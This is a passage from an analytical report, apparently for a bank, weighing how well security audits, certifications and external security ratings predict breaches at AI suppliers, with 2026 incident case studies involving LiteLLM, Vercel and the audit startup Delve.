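The draft describes the two falls as reductions of about 20% and 40% relative to the average. But relative to the full sample's rate of 1.2%, a fall of 0.4 points is a reduction of a third, and a fall of 0.7 points is a reduction of nearly 60%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so the percentage points are the figures to rely on rather than the percentages.

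The version later published in *Management Science* (Liu, 2025) describes the first test more narrowly, as covering inspections that identified deficiencies in how auditors tested computer systems rather than an auditor's first inspection of any kind. It still concludes that clients of auditors who improved this testing were significantly less likely to suffer breaches. The 0.4-point figure comes from the 2023 draft and may not be the final estimate.

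Other research makes Liu's explanation more plausible. *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) found that auditors with a breached client became more vigilant about cybersecurity at their other clients, and interviews with auditors supported this. It's less clear that inspections have fixed the underlying problem. The American Accounting Association's *Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation?* summarises research on inspection reports from 2019 to 2024, in which inspectors still found that both large and small audit firms tested computer systems poorly. Some auditors had not tested the controls of outside service companies, which are the usual subject of SOC reports.

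Liu's work is encouraging for the bank, but the evidence is indirect. Every company in the study had an auditor, so the study compares more careful audits with less careful ones, rather than audited companies with unaudited ones. A SOC 2 auditor tests many of the same controls, including logins and changes to software, so more careful SOC 2 audits might also reduce breaches. But the PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies' accounts, and SOC 2 auditors do not face that pressure in the same way. Only a quarter of the breaches in Liu's data involved hacking or malicious software. The rest included lost laptops, discarded papers and files sent to the wrong person, and the estimated reduction was slightly larger for these than for hacking. The bank cares about such accidents too, but someone who wanted to steal a model's weights would probably have to break in or bribe an employee.

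### Hospitals that attested to a federal standard

American hospitals provide evidence closer to certification. Under a federal programme called "meaningful use", the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and meet a set of standards, including some protection of patient data. Hospitals themselves attested to the government that they had met the standards, so the attestation was weaker than an independent auditor's opinion.

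Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared hospitals that attested to the first stage of the programme with hospitals that did not. They matched each attesting hospital with others whose characteristics suggested they had been about equally likely to attest, then applied difference-in-differences to the matched groups. Matching accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as size, but not for those they can't, such as how seriously managers take security.

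The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders.

The early rise in accidental breaches may have come from the new technology. A nurse who has just moved from paper files to a computer system can easily send a record to the wrong person. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* examined the effect of working towards the standard separately from the effect of attesting. Hospitals that introduced electronic records had about three times the risk of a breach, mostly because of accidents. Working towards the standard raised the risk of an accidental breach 1.77 times, but had no significant effect on the total number of breaches. It is therefore hard to separate the effect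 of attesting from the effect of the software that hospitals had to install first.

A software supplier usually does not replace its main product to get a SOC 2 report, so the bank need not expect the same rise in accidents. The absence of a link with malicious insider breaches is more worrying, because the bank's second concern, theft of the weights, includes theft by the supplier's own staff. An employee with a legitimate password can copy files without breaking any rule about who may log in. But these breaches are rare and hard to detect, so a study can easily miss an effect.

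Kwon and Johnson's earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), examined which organisations benefit from complying with security rules. Compliance may prevent breaches, but a breach may also change how well a hospital complies, so they estimated both effects together with a system of equations. This method gives the right answer only if they correctly identified factors that affect either compliance or breaches but not both. They also measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it.

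They found that compliance significantly improved security in hospitals whose security operations were immature, but made no difference in mature hospitals. This makes sense if the rules mostly require things that a well-run organisation already does. For example, a rule requiring user account reviews would greatly help a hospital that has never done one, but would only add paperwork at a hospital that already does them every month.

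If the same were true of AI suppliers, asking for a certificate would do more good at a small software company that resells a large developer's model than at the developer itself. In Liu's draft, however, breaches fell more at companies that had reported no weakness in their internal controls. After an auditor learned from a breach elsewhere, for example, the fall was 0.8 points at these companies and 0.4 points at those with a known weakness. The difference was only weakly significant, and reported weaknesses are a poor measure of security because companies do not always admit them, so it remains unclear whether scrutiny helps the worst-run suppliers most.

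### Figures from the schemes and their supporters

HITRUST reported that 0.59% of the environments it had certified suffered a breach in 2024, which it presents as a rate of 99.41% without a breach. That figure is less remarkable when compared with Liu's sample, in which 98.8% of ordinary listed companies had no known breach in an average year.

Even this comparison is rough, because an environment includes only the systems that an assessment covered, so a breach elsewhere in the same company would count in Liu's data but not in HITRUST's. The HITRUST figure also depends on certified organisations reporting their own breaches, and HITRUST has a commercial interest in a low number. Companies that complete a long and expensive assessment were also probably more careful than average to begin with. The certificate might still help buyers choose between suppliers, but to show that, HITRUST would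 have to publish the breach rate of similar companies without one, counted in the same way.

The UK government promotes Cyber Essentials by saying that organisations with the scheme's five protections in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Under-reporting should be less severe in insurance claims than in news reports of breaches, because a company has a financial reason to tell its insurer about an incident that it would rather hide from the public.

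The effect is also plausible, because many criminals scan the internet for machines with old software or default passwords, and the scheme requires companies to fix both. But 92% is a very large difference for five basic protections, and selection probably explains part of it. Companies that volunteer for a security scheme are likely to back up their files and train their staff as well. Some may also have fewer valuable records, or policies that cover less. Small British companies that certify their whole organisation can receive a basic insurance policy with the certificate. If the comparison includes these policies, it may include many companies that would never have thought they needed insurance, and their low number of claims is weak evidence that the protections work. The government, which created the scheme, also has an interest in its success.

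In 2015 Verizon reported that, in ten years of investigating breaches, its forensic team had never found a company that fully complied with PCI DSS, the standard for payment card data, when it was breached. Defenders of the standard can take this to mean that full compliance prevents breaches.

The main bias here is hindsight. PCI DSS contains hundreds of requirements, and a company that misses one is not fully compliant. An investigator who already knows how the thief got in can usually find a missed requirement that would have stopped it. Nobody examined similar companies that had not been breached as thoroughly. Many of them would have failed too, since Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing their assessment. Verizon sold such assessments as well as investigations, so it had a reason to blame the companies rather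 than the standard.

Verizon's second finding is more useful to the bank. It covers companies that had passed, whether or not they were later breached, so hindsight does not affect it. A supplier's certificate from January is therefore poor evidence that every control still works in October.

Selection can also make certified organisations worse than average. Edelman used automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads, and found that websites with the best-known trust seal were less trustworthy than those without it. The result held among complex commercial websites, so the tendency of simple, harmless sites to go without a seal does not fully explain it. TRUSTe, which issued the seal, did little to check applicants, so dishonest sites could obtain it easily. They also had more to gain from it than honest sites that visitors already trusted.

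Edelman's result does not imply that suppliers with SOC 2 reports are more likely to be breached, because these websites were misbehaving on purpose, whereas most breached companies are victims. But a supplier with weak security and no reputation also has more to gain from a report than a famous one does, and it will look for the least demanding auditor. In Edelman's data, the Better Business Bureau's seal, which had stricter entry requirements, did not attract untrustworthy sites in the same way. The bank could ask a certification body how many applicants it turned down last year, and an auditor how often it issues a qualified opinion.

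## How well do external security ratings predict breaches?

The bank can also check a supplier's security rating without asking the supplier for any documents. The rating is a score for an organisation's security, which companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard compute mainly from what they can observe from the internet. European banks have a legal reason to be interested in these ratings, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to continuously monitor the risks from their technology suppliers (*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, 2026).

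Ratings are much easier to test than audits, because a ratings company has dated scores for thousands of organisations, including ones that never wanted a score. Tests show that poorly rated companies suffer more breaches. But ratings companies and their business partners carried out most of these tests, and the link is too weak for a buyer to learn much about a single supplier from its rating.

### How a company gets its score

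The ratings company first works out which internet addresses belong to the organisation. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight did this. A researcher starts from the organisation's main website, looks for subsidiaries in news reports and financial filings, and then searches internet registries for the addresses allocated to each of them. A second researcher checks the result. By 2015 Bitsight had linked 1.8 billion addresses to organisations in this way.

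Next, scanning software contacts those addresses and checks which programs respond, whether they are out of date and whether their encryption works properly. Malware is harder to detect. Some malware joins infected computers into a botnet, a network that a criminal controls remotely. Analysts take apart a sample of the botnet's software, work out which web domains the infected computers will contact for instructions, and register some of those domains themselves. When a computer contacts one of them, analysts can use its address to identify the infected organisation.

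Finally, the ratings company combines the findings into a score. SecurityScorecard uses more than 200 types of measurement, according to Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*. For each type i, it compares the organisation with others that have an internet presence of similar size, and expresses the difference in standard deviations, zᵢ. The score is a weighted sum,

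w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

rescaled to run from 0 to 100 and converted to a grade from A to F. The weight wᵢ depends on how strongly that measurement correlated with past breaches. A company that exposes more remote-login services than others of its size therefore loses points, and loses more of them if companies like it have often had breaches.

Bitsight rates companies' security on a scale from 250 to 900. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) lists four inputs to the rating: infected machines (which count most), system upkeep, risky behaviour by staff, and known past breaches. Including past breaches may explain some of the rating's success at predicting new ones, since companies that have had one breach may be likely to have another.

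Most of these findings are signs of carelessness rather than causes of breaches. An expired encryption certificate seldom lets a thief in, but a company that forgets to renew one may also forget to fix more serious flaws. A company can therefore improve its rating more easily than its security. Organisations want to know which repairs would raise their score and by how much, and *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction* proposes a way to predict this. A supplier that follows such advice could renew every certificate and still leave old passwords active.

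### What the validation studies found

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard have each compared their own scores with publicly disclosed breaches. IHS Markit, a financial data company, tested Bitsight's ratings on listed companies. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, tested the same ratings against its own records in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (October 2022).

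| Study | Organisations and period | Outcome | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 27,458 companies over two years | 2,671 disclosed breaches | Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a breach as those rated 700 or higher | Bitsight, on its own product |
| Sohval | 16,583 organisations with a breach and 16,583 without, January 2019 to June 2023 | Disclosed breaches, excluding stolen laptops, theft by employees and accidental disclosures | Grade F was 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as grade A | SecurityScorecard, on its own product |
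| Marsh McLennan | About 12,000 organisations, 2018 to 2021 | Malicious attacks that customers reported for insurance | Organisations rated 300–500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or higher | Marsh McLennan, with ratings from Bitsight |
| IHS Markit | About 4,200 listed companies on average, January 2014 to July 2019 | Breaches in the following month | Breaches were generally more frequent below the industry's median rating, most consistently in North America | IHS Markit, a business partner of Bitsight |
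| Edwards and colleagues | 36,982 organisations in 2015 | Botnet infections | A strong link with file sharing and weak links with other findings | Two academics and a Bitsight employee, with Bitsight's data |

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard ran the studies of their own products and presumably paid for them. The other three studies list no outside funder, but all relied on data from Bitsight.

Marsh McLennan's study is the most useful to a buyer. It took each rating at the start of a year and counted incidents during that year, so the incidents could not have lowered the ratings. Its insurance records should also include attacks that newspapers never reported. The study covered almost 16,000 company-years with an incident rate of 2.35%, which implies roughly 375 incidents. Organisations rated 700–750 were 1.1 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or higher. The ratio was 1.5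 for those rated 650–700 and 3.2 for those rated 500–650.

Bitsight's overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor. The best was how quickly an organisation fixed known flaws in its software. Bitsight's formula gave that speed relatively little weight, and the company planned to change the formula as a result.

Bitsight supplied data on 365,000 organisations, but Marsh McLennan could match only about 12,000 of them to its customers. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* still describes the research as a comparison of 365,000 organisations. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) repeated that figure and called the study independent. Marsh McLennan did withhold its incident data from Bitsight, but its paper also advises readers to use Bitsight's measurements when they buy or sell insurance.

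Company size may explain part of the result, because the paper describes no adjustment for it. Marsh McLennan later did a similar study with SecurityScorecard, covering about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* reports an incident rate of 1.6% for companies with revenue below $100 million and 9.9% for those above $1 billion. Large companies also have lower Bitsight ratings. IHS Markit found an average of 605 for the largest listed companies in developed Europe and 667 for the smallest. A low rating may therefore partly reflect a company's size, and the difference in risk between two suppliers of the same size may be smaller than Marsh McLennan's ratios suggest.

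Sohval dealt with this problem by matching each group of breached organisations with others whose internet presence was similar in size. But SecurityScorecard also used these breaches to set the weights in its formula. The new weights raised the ratio between grades F and A by 79%, so the old formula must have given a ratio of about 7.7. Some of that gain could come from fitting the formula to chance patterns in this sample, and Sohval describes no separate set of breaches held back for testing. With about 200 weights and 33,000 organisations, the exaggeration may be small, but a buyer needs to know how well the score predicts next year's breaches.

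The breach dates are also uncertain. Sohval averaged each organisation's score over eight weeks around an estimated breach date. If the attacker broke in earlier than estimated, malware from the breach itself may have lowered the score.

*Risky Business* mainly measured botnet infections, although Bitsight has also promoted it, in Campanelli's *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, as evidence about breaches. File sharing by staff had a correlation of 0.73 with infections, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Encryption errors and risky services had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.18.

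Edwards and colleagues calculate that organisations with file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those without, but by their own equation this ratio applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee. Among organisations with any file sharing, 90% shared fewer than 0.02 files per employee, and at 0.02 the equation gives a ratio of about 12. They also ran a small preliminary check against actual breaches, which pointed the same way, but they wanted more research before drawing firm conclusions.

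### Independent work and disagreement between raters

The academics Sung Choi and M. Eric Johnson compared Bitsight ratings with breaches at American hospitals. Their sample included 594 hospitals, and those with low ratings were more likely to have a breach, according to Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion from Bitsight data on 62,000 organisations and its own claims records, as Araullo reports in *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*. The correlation has therefore appeared in several sets of breach records, though usually with Bitsight's ratings.

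Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, scored organisations from their websites because many small companies rent space from cloud providers and have no internet addresses of their own to scan. Their software records the technologies each site uses, such as its publishing system and defences against automated traffic. They trained a model on organisations that had suffered incidents in 2022 and 2023 and on nearly 4,000 others. When comparing a random victim with a random other organisation, the model gave the victim the higher risk score 92% of the time for a general set of cyber incidents and 87% for ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment.

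These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the comparison group from popular websites without matching it to the victims by size. One of the researchers also works for a risk analytics company. Accuracy fell to 79% when the team trained the model on the general incidents and tested it on ransomware. A score that predicts one kind of attack may therefore predict another less well, and theft of model weights has happened too rarely for anyone to test a rating against it.

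There is little evidence on whether different raters agree about the same company. CyberCompare, a consultancy, asked several vendors to scan the same test domain and found that their results differed significantly. The test covered only one domain, but nobody appears to have published a comparison across many companies.

The raters' own studies differ on which findings matter. Sohval found that weak encryption settings had the strongest correlation with breaches. In Marsh McLennan's study of Bitsight, encryption settings and certificates ranked ninth and eleventh among thirteen types of finding. Connect Europe's *Cyber Security Rating* (2025) says that some raters treat largely theoretical encryption flaws as critical. Connect Europe represents telecoms companies that dislike their scores, but Marsh McLennan's ranking gives the complaint some support.

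### Why a real correlation says little about one supplier

Suppose the bank could choose from 1,000 suppliers, and 12 of them will suffer a breach in the coming year. This is the 1.2% rate that Liu found among US listed companies. Suppose also that the 100 with the worst ratings suffer breaches at three times the rate of the rest. If r is the rate among the other 900, then

100 × 3r + 900 × r = 12,

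so r is 1%. Three of the 100 worst-rated suppliers will have a breach and 97 will not. The other nine breaches will happen among the 900 with better ratings. A bank that refused to deal with the worst 100 would turn away 97 suppliers that had no breach, and three-quarters of the breaches would still occur among the suppliers it was willing to use.

The real data show a similar pattern. Of the 934 breaches IHS Markit counted at North American companies, 379 (41%) were at companies rated above their industry's median.

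A much more accurate score would still have this problem. At one setting, Sarabi and colleagues' model flagged 78% of the organisations in the general incident data and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If it did equally well on the bank's 1,000 suppliers, it would flag about 9 of the 12 that were going to have a breach and 99 of the 988 that were not, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms.

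An insurer with thousands of customers can still profit from the correlation, because it needs to be right only on average. The bank can also get some value from it. In the example, a badly rated supplier has a 3% chance of a breach instead of 1%. If a breach would cost the bank $2 million, the extra risk costs $40,000 a year on average, which easily justifies asking the supplier about the findings behind its score. But small differences between good ratings mean very little. Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.1 between the top two bands would hardly help the bank choose between suppliers rated 740 and 760. Forrester (2024), a research company that reviews ratings products, warns that a rating "is not a quantitative measure of risk", only a score that correlates with it.

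### What a rating shows about an AI supplier

A scan can show whether an AI supplier neglects its public servers, whether its staff use outdated browsers and whether malware is running on its network. These findings are relevant to the safety of the bank's files and, less directly, of the weights. They are also more recent than most of the evidence in an annual audit report, so a sudden fall in the score is a good reason to call the supplier.

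However, the scan may cover the wrong computers. Edwards and colleagues warn that heavy use of cloud services can make a customer's network look smaller and the cloud provider's look larger. A small company that sells the bank a claims service may have little more than a website under its own name, while the bank's files are stored on rented machines that the rating attributes to the cloud provider.

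An AI developer that also rents out computers could get a lower security rating because of its customers' mistakes. Telecoms companies have already complained about raters blaming them for their subscribers' infected machines. After discussions with the industry, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard removed their industry scores for telecoms companies from their public websites, according to USTelecom's *Quantitative Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024).

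Even a complete map of a supplier's addresses would not show what happens inside its network. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the commercial platforms do not use internal records such as system logs and staff account directories. The bank therefore can't learn from a rating which of the supplier's employees can open the bank's files or copy the weights.

A rating also contains no evidence about the model itself. The scan doesn't test how many forged invoices the model catches or show where the training data came from. If the supplier moved the bank to a cheaper model, the rating would probably stay the same.

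## How can a supplier with clean reports still be breached?

A supplier with a good rating and a clean report can still be breached. An intruder may enter through a system that the auditor never examined. A control may fail after the auditor has tested it, or in a case the auditor did not sample. The weakness may lie with another company whose software the supplier uses. The report may also be wrong because the auditor did little testing. Incidents at AI companies in 2026 show how hard it can be for a buyer to tell these causes apart.

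### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets a company's software use many AI models through one connection. It often holds the keys to the company's accounts with all its model suppliers, which makes it attractive to thieves. The small company that sells the bank its claims service could run LiteLLM without the bank knowing.

On March 24, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python software. They were live for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched each computer it ran on for passwords, cloud access keys and database credentials, then sent what it found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. Mercor, a startup that recruits specialists to help AI developers train models, lost data in an attack linked to these releases.

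LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a program it used to scan its software for security flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. A customer of Mercor was therefore two companies away from the compromised scanner, and even a careful review of Mercor's own staff and passwords would not have revealed the problem.

A sound audit of LiteLLM could have made the attack harder. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, points out that LiteLLM gave Trivy and other tools access to every secret in its release system, including the key for publishing on PyPI. A scanner like Trivy does not need that key, and an auditor who asked which people and programs could publish a release should have objected. But the auditor could not have known that somebody would tamper with Trivy, and auditors generally like to see companies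 run such scanners.

The attack affected people who had installed LiteLLM from PyPI. It did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official packaged version, which fixes the version of every component. An audit report that covered only the hosted service could therefore have been completely accurate and still of no use to the people affected.

SOC 2 reports often have a narrow scope. For example, the AI evaluation organisation METR has made public its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), which covers the design of security controls on one named platform on August 1, 2025.

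### Context AI and the breach at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a breach on April 19. According to Trend Micro, it began about two months earlier with malware at Context AI, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google work account through the tool, then used that account to reach the employee's Vercel account and some of Vercel's internal systems.

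The attacker then decrypted settings that customers had stored with Vercel but had not marked as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading a setting back (Vercel, 2026). Vercel told customers to replace any passwords or keys among these settings. SOC 2 reports often leave it to customers to make choices such as which settings to mark.

An auditor reviewing how a company manages its suppliers usually starts with the company's list of them. An employee who signs up for a small tool may never add it to that list, and Vercel has not said whether it had approved this one. A sound audit could have checked whether staff could connect outside tools to their work accounts without permission, but it could not have kept malware off a computer at Context AI.

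### The allegations against Delve

Context AI and LiteLLM had both been customers of Delve, a startup whose software prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website called the company "certified" under both, although SOC 2 is not a certification. By the time of the malicious releases, Delve's customers already had reason to doubt their reports.

In March, an anonymous Delve customer who had compared notes with several others published an accusation against the company, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleges that Delve supplied fake evidence and wrote the conclusions that audit firms then signed. It also alleges that customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and that a public page listing a customer's security measures could go live before the customer had done any work.

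DeepDelver's employer was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. The price fell to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (hired experts trying to break in). At the $300 an hour that Schoenfeld assumed for audit work, $6,000 would pay for 20 hours, a tenth of the time promised for the penetration test. Even though work can be cheaper in other countries, the price would have given a buyer good reason to ask what the auditor actually did, but buyers normally see only the report.

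DeepDelver also relied on a leaked spreadsheet of customers' reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by IANS, a company that advises security managers, summarises the analysis. Nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors, appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence.

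Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud on its own, because auditors' opinions follow a standard form and many firms reuse descriptions of common controls. A more serious allegation is that conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, when no auditor could know whether the controls would work for the rest of the period.

Delve denied the accusations on March 20. It said that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It described the supposedly fake evidence as standard templates. On March 24, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases, it offered customers free new audits and penetration tests.

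Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave its programme around April 3, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). This decision does not show that the audits were false, because Delve was also accused of selling another startup's open-source software as its own. Chio noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that the allegations were still unproven on May 21. Neither a court nor the AICPA appears to have published a finding since.

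Even if all the allegations are true, they do not show that bad reports led to the breaches. Delve had hundreds of customers. At the 1.2% yearly rate that Liu found among listed companies, even 200 ordinary companies would have two or three known breaches a year, so two breached customers is about what one would expect by chance. But if nobody tested the controls, the reports gave buyers no information about the supplier's security, and buyers may have skipped their own checks because they had the reports.

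### A new report and another breach

Dholakia then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would replace its reports by recertifying with Vanta, another compliance-software company, and would look for independent auditors. LiteLLM also hired a security firm, Veria Labs, to examine its code. The firm's work and reports from independent researchers led LiteLLM to fix several flaws, including a critical one that could let a stranger bypass the login on some installations. A SOC 2 auditor does not normally read code closely enough to find such a flaw.

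On September 8, LiteLLM announced its updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, which it said an independent auditor had validated (*Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*). On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system published another malicious version of its software.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the breach to May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM published a file containing the master key to an experimental system. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and identified the key as one to cancel, but nobody cancelled it. The key still worked when an attacker used it on October 10, 136 days after it was published.

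The experimental system held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. The token gave the attacker control of all that code, and the attacker also used it to steal tokens from two engineers.

Normally an authorised engineer starts each release, and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM noticed after about 80 minutes and took another 80 to remove the last copies.

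The master key had been exposed for more than three months when LiteLLM announced its new report. LiteLLM did not say in its account of the attack whether the report covered the experimental system. If it didn't, the auditor had no reason to look there. Even if it did, the auditor's sample could have missed the key. For example, an auditor who checked 25 keys at random out of 100 that should have been cancelled would have had a 75% chance of missing the one that still worked.

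The auditor could not have tested the relaxed approval rule, because LiteLLM introduced it in October. A test in the summer would have found the stricter rule working, and the report would have been accurate for that period. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. A good auditor would have helped most by asking why an experimental system held a token with unlimited access. LiteLLM could have replaced it with a token that allowed much less, and the forgotten key would have mattered much less.

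### When the supplier chooses and pays the auditor

LiteLLM's new auditor may have done everything the standards require. The accusations against Delve raise a different worry, that an auditor can profit from doing less than the standards require.

Suppose an auditor earns $20,000 a year from a supplier and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of driving the supplier away, writing one costs the auditor 0.5 × 5 × $20,000 = $50,000 on average. If there is a 1% chance that anybody discovers the auditor ignored a problem, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 / 0.01 = $5 million before the auditor would make more money by reporting it. Honest auditors don't make this calculation, but dishonest ones can undercut their prices.

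A supplier often has little reason to want a stricter auditor. Chio, who runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, describes sales teams that race to get a SOC 2 report and buyers who stop asking questions once they have it. DeepDelver writes that their own company knew the ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them. It still expected customers to rely on the result.

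Other incentives favour honest reports. Accountants can lose their licences, and a large firm would risk far more than one fee by signing a false report. Some suppliers also want to know about their weaknesses. Pollution audits in India provide the best evidence of how well these incentives work when the client can choose a more lenient auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

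The researchers left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff then did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

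Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the difference.

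Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. They had more reason to clean up once they expected the regulator to learn their true pollution levels.

In the auditor's calculation above, random assignment and central payment remove most of the $50,000 that an honest report would cost, and back-checks raise the 1% chance of discovery. The experiment made these changes together, so it provides limited evidence of how much each would achieve alone.

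The same reform would probably improve SOC 2 reports too, but perhaps by less than in Gujarat. In both cases the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, while somebody else relies on the report. But SOC 2 audits are harder to recheck than chimney emissions, which a technician can measure again. A second auditor could repeat some SOC 2 tests, such as comparing employees' leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed, but could hardly repeat an interview or apply the same judgment to whether a company had assessed its risks properly. False reporting was also extremely common in Gujarat, and nobody knows how common it is in SOC 2. If it is rare, the reform would improve far fewer reports.

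Gujarat's regulator could also require audits and punish polluters. SOC 2 is voluntary, so a supplier that disliked a randomly assigned auditor could refuse the audit and show buyers something else. Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution itself, which the regulator wanted to reduce, whereas even an honest SOC 2 report describes controls. The hospital and financial studies gave modest evidence that better-audited controls reduce breaches.

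Large buyers could copy part of the arrangement without a regulator. If twenty banks used the same model supplier, they could choose an auditor together, share the cost and all receive the report. European financial companies already conduct joint audits of large cloud providers. But a supplier with thousands of customers can easily refuse a single small buyer.

### What the profession offers instead

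US accounting firms that perform SOC 2 examinations normally undergo peer review every three years. Another accounting firm examines a sample of their work, which must include SOC examinations. An auditor who signs reports without testing therefore runs some risk of being caught. But the firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer, just as the supplier chooses and pays its auditor. The reviewer also reads only the auditor's files and does not check the supplier's computers, so false evidence that convinced the auditor could also convince the reviewer.

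National accreditation boards assess the bodies that issue ISO 27001 certificates and can withdraw their accreditation. They also watch some of the audits, which makes this closer to a back-check. However, a body without accreditation can still sell what it calls an ISO 27001 certificate. The bank should look for the accreditation board's name on the certificate and confirm the accreditation with that board.

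Since December 2025, the AICPA's quality management standard has also required accounting firms to identify what could go wrong in their work, put safeguards in place and monitor the results. This may improve audits by conscientious firms, but a firm willing to write false reports can just as easily write a quality manual it doesn't follow. The AICPA's October 2026 draft revision of SOC 2 changes the criteria for judging suppliers but still lets suppliers choose their auditors.

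IANS advises companies to confirm that the auditor designed the tests and received no draft conclusions from the compliance-software company. It also suggests asking about business ties between the two and how many clients the auditor examines each year. Beyond these checks, the bank could ask the auditor to describe one test in detail, including where the list of items came from.

Continuous monitoring can catch problems between annual reports. Software connects to the supplier's systems and checks every day, for example, whether former employees still have accounts or whether releases need approval. It could have flagged LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule within a day. But LiteLLM had relaxed the rule deliberately, so an alert would have helped only if somebody had the authority to object.

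Monitoring also covers only the systems that the supplier connects. DeepDelver alleges that most of Delve's supposed connections were forms where customers uploaded screenshots, which an outsider would not have noticed from a page of green ticks. Even when the connections are real, the supplier decides whether to include an experimental system like the one that held LiteLLM's owner token. The bank could ask for a list of connected systems and compare it with the scope of the SOC 2 report, but it would still depend on the supplier to name any system missing from both.

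## What can an outside evaluator learn through controlled access?

Security audits and monitoring software examine how a supplier runs its company. Learning what the model does requires testing it, which an outsider can do without receiving a copy. Structured access means giving an outsider limited, supervised use of a model. Some evaluators can only send the model questions, while others read internal documents in the supplier's office. Deeper access lets the evaluator find more but also exposes more of the supplier's secrets, so the bank usually sees much less than the evaluator does.

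### Where the idea came from

When Toby Shevlane wrote *Structured access* (2022), AI researchers were debating whether to publish models that criminals could misuse. Shevlane argued that the central question was how to structure access, since a developer could let others use a model without giving them a copy. This need not make models less transparent or leave every decision to technology companies, because governments could regulate access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) presents structured access as a way for academics to study models that only companies can afford to build, but leaves open how to choose those academics fairly.

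Trask, Bluemke and colleagues developed a related idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret test invoices, a supplier has secret weights, and both want to reveal only the score. Ideally, neither would see the other's secret, and the score would reveal little about either. Each could also check that the other had supplied the genuine invoices or weights and that the score was calculated correctly, and agreed rules would determine who may run which test. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes a plan for outside researchers to use this approach to audit the systems that recommend content at Twitter and Microsoft.

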